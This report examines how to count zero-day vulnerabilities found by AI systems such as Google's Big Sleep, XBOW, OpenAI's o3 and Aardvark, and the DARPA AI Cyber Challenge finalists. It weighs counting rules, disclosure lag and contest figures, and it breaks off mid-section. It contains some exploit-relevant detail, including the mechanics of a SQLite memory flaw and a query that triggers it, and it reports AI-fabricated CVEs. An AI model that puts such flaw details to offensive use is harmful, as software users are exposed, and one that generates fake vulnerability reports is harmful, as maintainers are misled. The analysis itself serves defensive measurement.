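# Zero-day vulnerabilities found by AI systems in 2024 and 2025, and their use in forecasts

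## Deciding what counts as a zero-day found by AI

A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that a program's maintainers do not know about when somebody finds it. For decades people found these flaws, mostly with automatic testing tools. In late 2024 AI systems also began to find them in widely used software. The number they find is an obvious measure to use in forecasting AI's future ability to attack and defend computers, but it can vary several-fold depending on the rules for what to include.

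### Vulnerabilities, fuzzing and two meanings of "zero-day"

Most programming errors don't affect security. The CVE Program runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, in which each entry (a "CVE") has its own number. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means that an attacker can use it to read data, change data or stop the system from working.

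The standard automatic method for finding such weaknesses is fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it fail. Someone must first write a fuzz target, a short piece of code that passes the inputs to the part of the program under test. By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, a service that fuzzes open-source software, had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects. Many fuzzers use code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the inputs reach, to guide which inputs they try next. But Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) explains that a fuzzer can reach every line of a function and still miss a flaw that appears only under particular settings or in a particular state.

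"Zero-day" has two meanings. Google and many others reserve the word for a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, while some researchers and companies apply it to any new flaw, exploited or not, as SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* points out. A count of AI finds needs the wider meaning, because defenders who find a flaw try to tell the maintainers before any attacker learns of it. Flaws that fit the narrower meaning can then be called "exploited zero-days".

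Google's threat analysts publish the best-known count of exploited zero-days. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They sort the flaws by product, vendor and type of attacker, but not by who first found them or with what tool. A flaw is counted only when an attacker uses it and a defender notices, so the rise from 78 to 90 reflects attackers' choices and defenders' ability to detect attacks, not growth in AI capability. Google also revises the figures after publication. Its review of 2024 had put that year at 75 and 2023 at 98.

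The two classes can overlap. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Google caught criminals who had apparently used a large language model to find a way past two-factor authentication in a system administration tool. Cases like this are a reason to record the two classes in separate columns, since adding the columns would count the same flaw twice.

### From suspicion to fix

A find passes through several stages, and a counter can stop the clock at any of them.

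| Stage | What a count taken here includes |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Every passage of code that the system marks as doubtful, its own mistakes among them |
| Reproduced failure | Inputs that make the program misbehave, whether or not an attacker would gain anything |
| Report | Whatever the finder thought worth sending |
| Maintainers' acceptance | What the people who know the code regard as a security flaw under their current policy |
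| CVE | Published catalogue entries, including duplicates and false ones, but no accepted flaw that lacks a number |
| Fix | Repaired flaws only; those still in the queue drop out |

The number of vulnerabilities an AI system reports can be much higher than the number a project's developers accept. In May 2026, curl, a tool and code library for internet transfers with more than twenty billion installations, received a report from a scan of about 178,000 lines of its code by Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced a month earlier and released only to selected organisations. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the project's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation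 already mentions, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

A larger batch came in November 2026 from OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a test case to reproduce it. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as plain bugs and three as no bug at all. They found that the patch proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real bugs, and most of the rejections were about whether a bug was a security vulnerability. Reproducing a failure does not by itself show that it matters to security. The acceptance rates of May and November (one in five and one in nine) also don't show a trend in the quality of AI reports, because curl had in the meantime raised its threshold for calling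 a flaw a low-severity vulnerability.

Relying on the public, numbered CVE catalogue does not avoid these judgements, because it can include false flaws and omit real ones. In July 2026 six new CVEs described serious memory flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated three of them critical. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, compiled the official versions and ran the test inputs from the advisories. None caused a crash. Some advisories named functions that did not exist in the version listed as vulnerable, and one cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines. Berger judged 54 of 55 advisories from the same account to be fabrications, probably written by a language model. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that MITRE, the non-profit organisation that assigned the numbers, had not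 contacted the developers. The entries were taken down after complaints from several parties. The catalogue can also omit real flaws in SQLite, because its developers never request CVEs themselves and a flaw they repair may never receive a number.

Acceptance by the maintainers is the best of the six stages for counting AI finds, because maintainers know the code and have little reason to flatter the finder. But their standards differ between projects and change over time, so careful counters record which standard applied.

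### Big Sleep's SQLite find of October 2024

One early find, a memory flaw in SQLite, is documented closely enough to follow through all the stages. Big Sleep, an AI agent (a language model that uses tools in a loop), found it in early October 2024. Big Sleep is a joint project of Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Project Zero knew of no earlier public case in which an AI agent had found a new, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

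The team had given the agent a narrow task called variant analysis, which means starting from a recent code change and looking for related mistakes nearby. They thought this suited the language models of the day better than an open-ended search because it gave the models a concrete theory to start from. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and discarded the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a prompt containing the developers' description of a change and the exact lines altered, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that might remain. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and could browse the source code and run the program in a debugger.

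In the successful run, the change concerned search conditions on "virtual tables", whose contents come from program code instead of stored data. The agent hypothesized that SQLite mishandled some of these conditions. The agent's first test, adapted from one that came with the change, failed to run because it relied on a module missing from that build. The agent identified the cause, searched the code for a virtual table that the build included, and chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. The query `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1` then crashed the program.

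For each condition in a query, SQLite records the number of the column concerned, using -1 for the row identifier because it is not an ordinary column. The function that plans queries on `generate_series` did not handle this case. It subtracted one and used the result, -2, as a position in an array of seven slots, so the program would write to the memory before the array. In the build that the agent tested, a debugging check halted the program before the write. Release builds omit such checks. In the team's tests of those builds, the write damaged a neighbouring pointer (a stored memory address) that the program follows a moment later, which an attacker could probably exploit.

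The agent was vague about what it was looking for, and the flaw it triggered differed slightly from the one it had suspected. It explained the cause correctly and wrote a summary that was almost ready to send only after it had produced a crash. Someone counting flaws when the agent first suspected one would have recorded the wrong flaw.

Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the OSS-Fuzz build of SQLite left out `generate_series`, and another fuzzing setup contained an older version of the function, without the mistake. The team then tried to find the flaw again with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, after checking that the starting inputs contained both `generate_series` and `rowid`, but AFL had found nothing after 150 CPU-hours. This is limited evidence for the agent, because AFL works poorly on query languages, where most random changes produce an invalid query. The team thought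 that a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep. The comparison also covered only one flaw, chosen because the agent had already found it, and the team did not report how many code changes the agent examined without finding a flaw.

SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report. The flaw had not appeared in any official release, so no ordinary user was exposed.

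### Rules to fix before counting

Even this well-documented case leaves a counter with decisions to make, and making them after seeing the data invites a convenient answer.

To count, a find must first be new, meaning that the maintainers did not know of the flaw, even if it resembles one they have already repaired. This rule excludes synthetic vulnerabilities, which contest organisers plant so that they know what there is to find. The CVE Program likewise forbids assigning CVE numbers to flaws created on purpose for teaching or research. Big Sleep's October 2024 find in SQLite was new, but it existed only in development code, and practice on such code varies. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CVE numbering authority (an organisation entitled to assign CVE numbers), requires that a flaw be present in released software, but CVE-2019-19317 was assigned to a SQLite bug that never reached a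 release. Big Sleep's find is not in SQLite's table of recent CVEs, so a tally drawn from that table would miss it. A measure of the ability to find flaws should include it, with a note that the code was unreleased, because that ability does not depend on when software is released.

Deciding whether a bug is a security flaw is harder for SQLite than for most programs. Its developers regard almost all CVEs against it as ordinary bugs, because the attacker can already run arbitrary database commands and needs no bug to bring the system down. The flaw Big Sleep found also requires a hostile query. It is in an extension that comes with the command-line program, and SQLite's table lists several flaws in such extensions as outside the core library. The case for including it is that it corrupts memory, which can let an attacker do more than cause a crash, although Project Zero called it only "likely"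 exploitable and published no working attack. A workable rule is to require a specific security impact and record its severity, so that others can apply a stricter standard.

A flaw counts as AI-found if an AI system located and reproduced it, even if a person checked the report before sending it. The SQLite flaw qualifies because the agent did both, although people chose the target, filtered the changes and wrote the prompt. They chose SQLite after another team's AI system had found a lesser flaw there in a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

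The 26 vulnerabilities that Google announced in November 2024 are a borderline case. One of them, CVE-2024-9143 in the encryption library OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades. A language model wrote and corrected the fuzz targets and helped sort the crashes, but an ordinary fuzzer triggered them. Google called all 26 "found with AI". Adding them to the single SQLite flaw would raise the count from one to 27, so they belong on a separate line.

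Finders' own estimates of how the work was split between AI and humans are little help, because nobody can check them. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes a researcher who described a 2026 find in the Apache ActiveMQ software as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". A log is more useful because it can show which steps the model carried out. Garrity also found that Chrome's CVE numbers had risen by 563 per cent and suspected AI tools were the cause, but Google had not confirmed this. The rise adds nothing to the tally until someone attributes individual flaws to AI.

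The CVE Program has a usable test for duplicates. Two flaws are separate if developers can fix one independently of the other, and in case of doubt they get one CVE number. Products that share the same faulty code also share a number. The test isn't always followed, and SQLite's table lists two 2026 CVEs for exactly the same problem. Big Sleep's find counts once, no matter how many different queries trigger it, because the cause is always the same faulty calculation in one function.

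Each find also needs a date, and the year in its CVE number is a poor guide. That year may be when the vulnerability was disclosed, when the record was published or when the number was reserved; CVE-2025-7458, for example, refers to a SQLite bug that the developers had fixed in March 2023. The discovery date is closest to what a forecaster wants to know, but not every finder states it, whereas every public find has a publication date. The safest course is to order the finds by publication date and note the discovery date where it is available. Because of the disclosure lag, the time between the two dates, the most recent months of any count are incomplete. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* confirms that Big Sleep found its SQLite vulnerability in early October, that the developers patched it within hours of the report, and that Google announced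 it at the start of November. That lag of about a month would be enough to move a December discovery into the next quarter's count.

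## Compiling the finds of 2024 and 2025

The best-known AI finds of 2024 both came from Google. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, and fuzzing with new targets written by a language model found 26 flaws. In 2025, other companies and researchers announced finds. Some counted reports, while others counted CVEs, and the role of their systems ranged from flagging suspicious code to running the whole search.

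### The SQLite flaw that attackers already knew

Big Sleep's next publicised find, CVE-2025-6965, was also in SQLite. A database query can include aggregate terms, such as sums and averages, and a query with more of these terms than available columns could corrupt memory. Google called the flaw critical, but Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* gives it 7.2 on the standard ten-point severity scale, which is in the band below critical.

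Google's threat analysts saw traces of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw but could not identify it, a spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. SQLite's developers patched it in late June 2025. On 15 July, Walker (2025) announced in *A summer of security* that Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

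It is hard to say how much the clues helped. Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence, remarked in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (2025) that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to read through two versions of the source code to find the flaw. If the agent also had two versions to compare, its search was much narrower than a search of the whole program. Google refused to give SecurityWeek further details, and the magazine's reporter could find no earlier reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw (*Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*). That doesn't refute Google's claim, since an attack stopped in time leaves no victims to report it, but it means the claim rests on Google's word.

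The flaw Big Sleep located was a zero-day, but Google says it was patched before attackers exploited it. It is less clear whether the flaw counts as AI-found, because Google does not mention in its statements whether the agent also reproduced it. For forecasters, the find mostly shows that an AI system can track down a flaw that people already have reason to think exists. It belongs in the record with a note that the search was guided, but not in measurements of unaided search.

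### Big Sleep's batch of 20 and later finds

In early August 2025 Google announced 20 Big Sleep finds, mostly in open-source software. They included flaws in FFmpeg, a toolkit that browsers and video players use to process media files, and in the image editor ImageMagick. Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* also reported a medium-impact issue in Redis, a database. The figure counts reports. In a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Google's vice-president of security, Heather Adkins, wrote that the company had "reported the first 20 vulnerabilities" found with the system. Google withheld the details until maintainers had fixed the flaws, so at first outsiders could not check how serious they were or whether any two had the same cause.

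According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, the agent found and reproduced each flaw autonomously, and a human expert reviewed the findings before Google reported them. All 20 therefore qualify as AI-found. But rejecting bad reports makes the system look more accurate than it is, and the figure of 20 doesn't show how many the reviewer rejected.

The finds with the best evidence came later in the year. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.1 and iPadOS 26.1* (2025), which lists the fixes in an update of 3 November, credits Google Big Sleep with five CVEs in WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Two of the flaws could let malicious web content corrupt memory, and the other three could let it cause a crash. Apple also thanked Big Sleep for help with WebKit that did not lead to a CVE. The evidence for these five is stronger than for the August batch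 because Apple, which maintains WebKit, accepted and fixed them.

Google refers readers to a public issue tracker for Big Sleep's disclosed finds, so a total has to be compiled from separate reports. The two SQLite flaws, the batch of 20, the five WebKit flaws and an FFmpeg bug that caused a dispute in October add up to 28 if none overlap, but some may well do so. Adkins called the 20 Big Sleep's "first" although Google had already announced both SQLite flaws, and it is unclear whether the batch includes them. PiunikaWeb (2025) described further tracker entries for flaws, mostly of low or medium severity, that Google reported to FFmpeg in mid-August and September. The outlet took them to be part of the August batch, but Google had already reported every flaw in that batch by early August. A careful entry for Big Sleep would read "at least 20 reported", with eight that these sources link to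 a fix: two in SQLite, five in WebKit and one in FFmpeg.

### Finds by other companies and researchers

Microsoft used Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff, to look for flaws in bootloaders, the programs that start a computer's operating system. SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot* reported 20 flaws, for which the maintainers had released fixes in February 2025, before Microsoft announced the work. Eleven were in GRUB2, which is common on Linux machines, and nine were in U-Boot and Barebox, which are common in embedded devices. Microsoft said its analysts uncovered the flaws, while Copilot helped them identify "potential security issues" and saved about a week of work. TechRadar's *Microsoft has its AI-powered Security Copilot discover a whole host* instead credited Copilot with the discovery. By Microsoft's account, Copilot pointed to possible flaws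 and people did much of the remaining work, so these finds don't meet the definition of AI-found.

The Linux kernel flaw CVE-2025-37899 falls short for a different reason. OpenAI's o3 model located it but had no tools to run the code and reproduce it. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes an audit of ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the kernel, that used o3 through its API without an agent framework. o3 found that when a user logs off, the server frees an object in memory that another thread, serving another connection, may still be using. Programs often prevent this by counting how many parts of the code are using an object and freeing it only when the count reaches zero, but this object had no such count. Seeing the problem requires thinking about several connections at once. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language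 model finding a flaw of this kind, according to a passage Willison quotes on his weblog. The find still deserves its own row, because it shows what a model could do in May 2025 just by reading code.

XBOW, a company that sells an automated system for attacking customers' computers to find their weak points, reported by far the largest number. It entered the system on HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws, and the system reached first place on the US leaderboard. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* puts the number of submissions at nearly 1,060 and gives these outcomes:

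| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (mostly acknowledged but not resolved) | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

Companies had accepted 433 of the 886 reports that had received a verdict, or 49 per cent. XBOW claimed in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real issue, which its own breakdown contradicts. It also claimed to have reported "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives another figure, 285. The severity ratings don't resolve the discrepancy, because they cover many reports that programme owners had rejected or not yet judged. Owners rated 885 of XBOW's reports from the preceding 90 days, 54 of them as critical, but had accepted only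 433 in total.

Not all the rejected reports were mistaken. A duplicate describes a flaw that someone else reported first, so it is not new but may be accurate. Many of the "informative" reports broke a programme's rules, for instance by covering third-party software. XBOW's system also reproduced its finds. To confirm cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website run hostile code in a visitor's browser, it used an automated browser to open the page and check that the planted code had run. Staff reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required.

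The accepted finds can therefore count as AI-found, but most differ from a flaw in SQLite because XBOW was testing companies' live systems, where a flaw may exist on only one website. One exception, a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' remote-access product GlobalProtect, affected more than 2,000 machines. Under the CVE Program's rules, it counts as one vulnerability, no matter how many of the affected companies receive a report.

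OpenAI launched Aardvark, an agent that searches code for security flaws, on 30 October 2025. The company said Aardvark had found "numerous" vulnerabilities in open-source projects, ten of which had received CVE numbers, so a count of zero-days can include only those ten. OpenAI also advertised a 92 per cent detection rate, but that comes from a test on known and synthetic vulnerabilities, which don't belong in the count.

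AISLE, another seller of AI code analysis, claims more than 350 CVEs in 12 months. The claim comes from a marketing post about finds in August 2026 and has no breakdown by year, so it doesn't show how many were from 2025. The company's FFmpeg results from July and August 2026 illustrate how much a total depends on the stage at which bugs are counted. AISLE counted 28 valid security bugs, of which 13 had CVE numbers.

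### The record and its totals

The table lists the main public finds outside DARPA's contest, in order of publication.

| Published | System | Number and stage | Human role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Big Sleep (SQLite) | 1 fixed | People chose the target and filtered the code changes | Google Project Zero |
| November 2024 | OSS-Fuzz with AI-written fuzz targets | 26 reported | People built the process; an ordinary fuzzer triggered the flaws | Google |
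| Early 2025 | Security Copilot | 20 fixed | Analysts ran the search | Microsoft, SC Media |
| May 2025 | o3 | 1 CVE | A researcher chose the code | Heelan |
| Mid-2025 | XBOW | About 1,060 submitted, 433 accepted | Staff reviewed each report | XBOW |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep (CVE-2025-6965) | 1 fixed | Threat analysts supplied clues | Walker, The Record |
| August 2025 | Big Sleep (batch) | 20 reported | An expert reviewed the findings | TechRadar |
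| October 2025 | Aardvark | 10 CVEs | Unclear | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Big Sleep (WebKit) | 5 CVEs, fixed | Apple credits only the agent | Apple |

Microsoft, XBOW and OpenAI each counted the finds of a product they were promoting. Google's announcements about Big Sleep also advertised its AI work. Only the last row comes from the software's maintainer rather than the finder.

It is tempting to add up the numbers, but the answer depends almost entirely on which rows go in:

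| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Every number as announced, with XBOW's submissions | About 1,144 |
| XBOW's accepted reports in place of its submissions | 517 |
| No XBOW, because it tested live systems | 84 |
| Also without OSS-Fuzz, Security Copilot and o3, where AI did only part of the work | 37 |
| Also without the August batch, which is a count of reports | 17 |

XBOW alone makes up 93 per cent of the largest total. None of the five totals reliably measures how many zero-days AI systems found in these two years, because each adds together flaws counted at different stages. The rows may also overlap, and they give little information about the effort involved, such as whether a system searched ten projects or ten thousand to find ten flaws.

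The yearly counts depend on whether finds are dated by publication or by discovery. Excluding XBOW, 27 finds were published in 2024 and 57 in 2025. But the 57 include 20 bootloader flaws published by Microsoft, which maintainers had fixed by February 2025, so the analysts may have found them in 2024. If they found all 20 that year, a count by discovery date would show a decrease, from 47 in 2024 to 37 in 2025.

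### Disclosure lag

Google reported the OpenSSL flaw, one of its batch of 26, on 16 September 2024. A fix appeared on 16 October, and Google announced the batch in November. Because of this ordinary disclosure lag, anyone counting announced AI finds at the end of October would have missed the flaw.

Some finds from late 2025 became public only in 2026. Apple's *About the security content of Safari 26.2* credits Big Sleep with CVE-2025-46299, a WebKit flaw that could reveal an application's internal state, but Apple added that entry on 9 January 2026. The flaw is number 299518 in WebKit's public bug tracker, which numbers entries in order, and the update of 3 November 2025 already fixed bugs with higher numbers. The bug must therefore have been filed by then, at least 67 days before Apple added the entry. A tally of 2025 finds that closed on 31 December would not include it.

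Such delays appear to be common, judging by Google Project Zero's own reports, which are separate from Big Sleep's. Project Zero lists 39 reports from 2025. Vendors did not fix 16 of the reported bugs until 2026, between 47 and 201 days after receiving the reports, and one bug was still open in mid-March.

### FFmpeg's complaint

Google changed its disclosure rules in July 2025 partly to make these delays visible. Under the trial policy described by Willis (2025), within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero and Big Sleep announce which project received the report, which product it concerns and when the 90-day deadline for a fix expires. They withhold technical details until that deadline or, if the maintainers fix the flaw sooner, for up to 30 days after the fix. Willis argued mainly that a fix in shared code protects nobody until the companies that build on that code include the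 fix in their own products, and that early notice would help those companies prepare.

The policy added public deadlines to a growing workload at FFmpeg, which volunteers largely write and maintain. On 8 August 2025, FFmpeg maintainer Niedermayer (2025) told fellow developers in *fuzzer and security issues* that the rate of new issues seemed to be rising and that they now included fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep. The project had 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz alone, and the continuing arrival of security issues had helped to delay its next major release.

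The quarrel became public in October over a medium-impact bug in FFmpeg's decoder for a video format used in *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. The developers fixed the bug but called the report "CVE slop". *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (It's FOSS) quotes their objection that a trillion-dollar company was using AI to find flaws in "people's hobby code" and then expecting volunteers to fix them. They wanted Google to pay for the work or stop sending bug reports, according to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* (2025). TechSpot connected the dispute to Nick Wellnhofer, who was giving up maintaining libxml2, a library found in nearly every operating system, partly because he received so many minor security reports.

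Some of Slashdot's readers defended Google, pointing out that the age of the game offers no protection, because an attacker can make a new file in the old format and send it to any program that still decodes it. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard argued that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public. Willis had conceded that early notices could bring some vendors "unwelcome noise", but thought a simple policy for everyone was worth it. Google was also developing an AI agent that writes fixes. Popa and Flynn (2025) presented it on 6 October in *Introducing CodeMender*, arguing that people alone would find it increasingly hard to keep up with the flaws AI discovers.

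A proposed fix does not resolve the complaint about who does the work, because somebody still has to check it, and at FFmpeg that person is usually a volunteer. The *Rebel Assault II* bug counts under the rule of maintainers' acceptance, since FFmpeg's developers fixed it, whatever they thought of the report. But where volunteers are short of time, the number of flaws accepted and fixed depends on how many hours they can spare as well as on how many flaws AI systems find.

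## Reading the results of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Announcements of AI-found vulnerabilities in 2024 and 2025 don't report misses, so nobody knows how many flaws Big Sleep or XBOW overlooked. Contest organizers can count misses if they plant the flaws themselves. DARPA ran the largest contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Its results are unusually detailed, but one of the headline figures has since been misquoted.

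### From planted flaw to score

The entrants were cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the contest worked. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final, and seven qualified through a semifinal in August 2024. In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours while their makers had no access to them. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The study draws on the contest's database and the finalists' source code, but it is not independent, because its authors include the leader of the winning team and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers.

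The organisers copied real open-source projects, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and inserted flaws into the copies. They modelled most of the flaws on old vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand, so that no language model could have been trained on them. A few were real flaws found during preparation. Some challenges covered a whole codebase. In others, the system had to find flaws in a recent change, a narrower task that resembles Big Sleep's variant analysis. The organisers also supplied the fuzz targets, so the systems did not have to write their own.

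To score points for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six. The patch had to build, pass the project's tests and stop every proof that any team had submitted for that flaw. Systems could also earn up to one point for judging whether another tool's warning was correct, and up to seven for a "bundle" that matched a flaw's proof, patch and warning. A wrong match turned the bundle's points into a penalty. Proofs and patches lost value steadily, falling to half by the deadline, which was 6 or 12 hours after a challenge opened.

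The organisers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90 per cent accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 40 per cent lost only 13 per cent of its points. Wrong reports matter more to maintainers, who have to read every one, than they did in this scoring.

### What the language models added

All seven finalists ran ordinary fuzzers, and five also used language models in two ways. The models improved the fuzzing, mostly by writing short Python programs that generated promising starting inputs. They also looked for suspicious code and tried to construct an input that would trigger the flaw. A model's failed attempt could still be a good starting input for a fuzzer, and the fuzzer's coverage showed which code the model had not yet reached.

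The top three teams divided the work differently. Team Atlanta, the winner, ran many independent methods in parallel, including eight patching agents. Trail of Bits, in second place, broke the job into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where conventional tools fell short. Theori, in third place, built its system around a list of suspected bugs and had AI agents direct most of the work.

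To judge how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain fuzzer on them under favourable conditions. They used only the fuzz targets that led to a flaw and ran each three times, for up to six hours on 16 processor cores. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats such as XML. The contest's systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in challenges that pointed to a recent code change. The researchers credit language models with most of this gain, because even a team that added nothing else to plain fuzzing found several of the 22. But the systems found 54 planted flaws in all, and plain fuzzing, which is older than language models, also found the other 32.

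Reliability affected the ranking more than search technique did. Team Atlanta scored 393 points, against 219 for Trail of Bits and 211 for Theori, and built most of its lead after both rivals' systems had stopped working partway through the contest. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalties. Lacrosse, in last place, produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three. Contest scores can therefore rise because of more reliable engineering as well as better models.

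### Two denominators and seven systems

DARPA's programme manager presented the results on stage in August 2025. According to Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. He gave these as 77 and 61 per cent, but DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now has 86 and 68 per cent. Only the denominator differs:

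| | Out of 70 (stage) | Out of 63 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| 54 found | 77% | 86% |
| 43 patched | 61% | 68% |

According to an editor's note on the web page, the organisers reviewed the total and reduced it from 70 to 63. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, in 48 challenges. They left out five of the final's 53 challenges, which had no fuzz targets and did not affect the scores. Those five may have held the other seven flaws, though neither source confirms this. The higher percentages are the ones to use, but DARPA's page wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the vulnerabilities identified. It is a share of all those planted. The systems patched 80 per cent of the flaws they found.

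The 43 patches passed automatic tests, but that doesn't prove they are correct. Zhang and colleagues had two AI agents write patches for the same flaws and asked human reviewers to check those that passed every automatic test. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the 43 may have similar faults.

All these percentages combine the results of seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead credits the 77 per cent to an "AI agent" in its executive summary and to "one AI system" in its chapter on cyberattacks. The mistake was already in an October 2025 update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The 2026 chapter adds that the agent placed in the top 5 per cent of more than 400 mostly human teams. The final was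 between seven automated systems, so the chapter seems to have confused two contests. The executive summary also refers to 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". Nobody can calculate that share, because nobody knows how many unplanted flaws the software contained.

In the study's data, Team Atlanta submitted 43 accurate proofs, one per flaw, more than any other team. No system therefore proved more than 43 planted flaws, which is 68 per cent of 63, or 61 per cent of 70. Team Atlanta's true share is probably lower, since accurate proofs appear to include those for real flaws. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, reported 28 finds. Six were real flaws, leaving 22 planted ones, or 35 per cent of 63.

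### What $152 bought

Carney put the finalists' total spending at about $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, and the cost per successful task at about $152. A successful task could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a warning or a bundle, so $152 is not the cost of finding a vulnerability. If $152 is total spending divided by successes, there were about 2,360 successes. But the study's figures add up to only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after duplicates are removed, so most of the successes were probably repeat proofs, like Lacrosse's 1,200.

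The same spending divided by the 72 distinct flaws DARPA reported (54 planted and 18 real) comes to about $5,000 per flaw. This is still a low estimate of the cost of such a search, because it excludes two years of development and the organisers' work preparing the code.

### The 18 real flaws

Of the competition's finds, only the 18 real flaws that DARPA reported belong in a count of zero-days. Six were in C code and 12 in Java. The teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java code, and wrote three without a proof that triggered the flaw.

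Carney's slides mark one of the six C flaws, in the Linux system manager systemd, as a "replay". According to DARPA's web page, the maintainers discovered and patched one of the C flaws in parallel. The contest's copy of systemd dated from December 2024, more than six months before the final, so it could contain a flaw that the maintainers had since fixed. Unless the dates show that the contest system found the flaw before the maintainers did, it does not count as a zero-day, which leaves 17 zero-days. The find is still evidence of ability, because the systems ran on an isolated network and could not look up the fix.

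Zhang and colleagues list 25 real flaws in ten projects, 10 in C and 15 in Java, with 12 patched. That is more than DARPA listed, and they do not explain the difference. They also cannot tell which flaws language models found, because each system mixed several methods and the logs are incomplete. The systems located and reproduced the flaws without human help, so the flaws count as AI-found. But ordinary fuzzing may have contributed heavily to these finds, as it did to Google's 26 finds of November 2024, so the record should list them separately.

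### Growth since the semifinal

The August 2024 semifinal used copies of Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika. DARPA (2024) reported that competitors found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them, and found one real bug, in SQLite. According to Openwall (2024), Team Atlanta found that bug and SQLite's developers fixed it.

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
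| Systems pooled | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Code repositories | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The number of real flaws found rose from 1 to 18, but the final covered more than five times as many repositories, and searching more code should turn up more flaws even if the systems have not improved. Real finds per repository rose from 0.20 to 0.64. If a quantity grows at a constant rate from *a* to *b* in 12 months, its doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*). This gives a doubling time of 2.9 months for the total and about 7 months for finds per repository.

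The result is fragile, as a few variations show:

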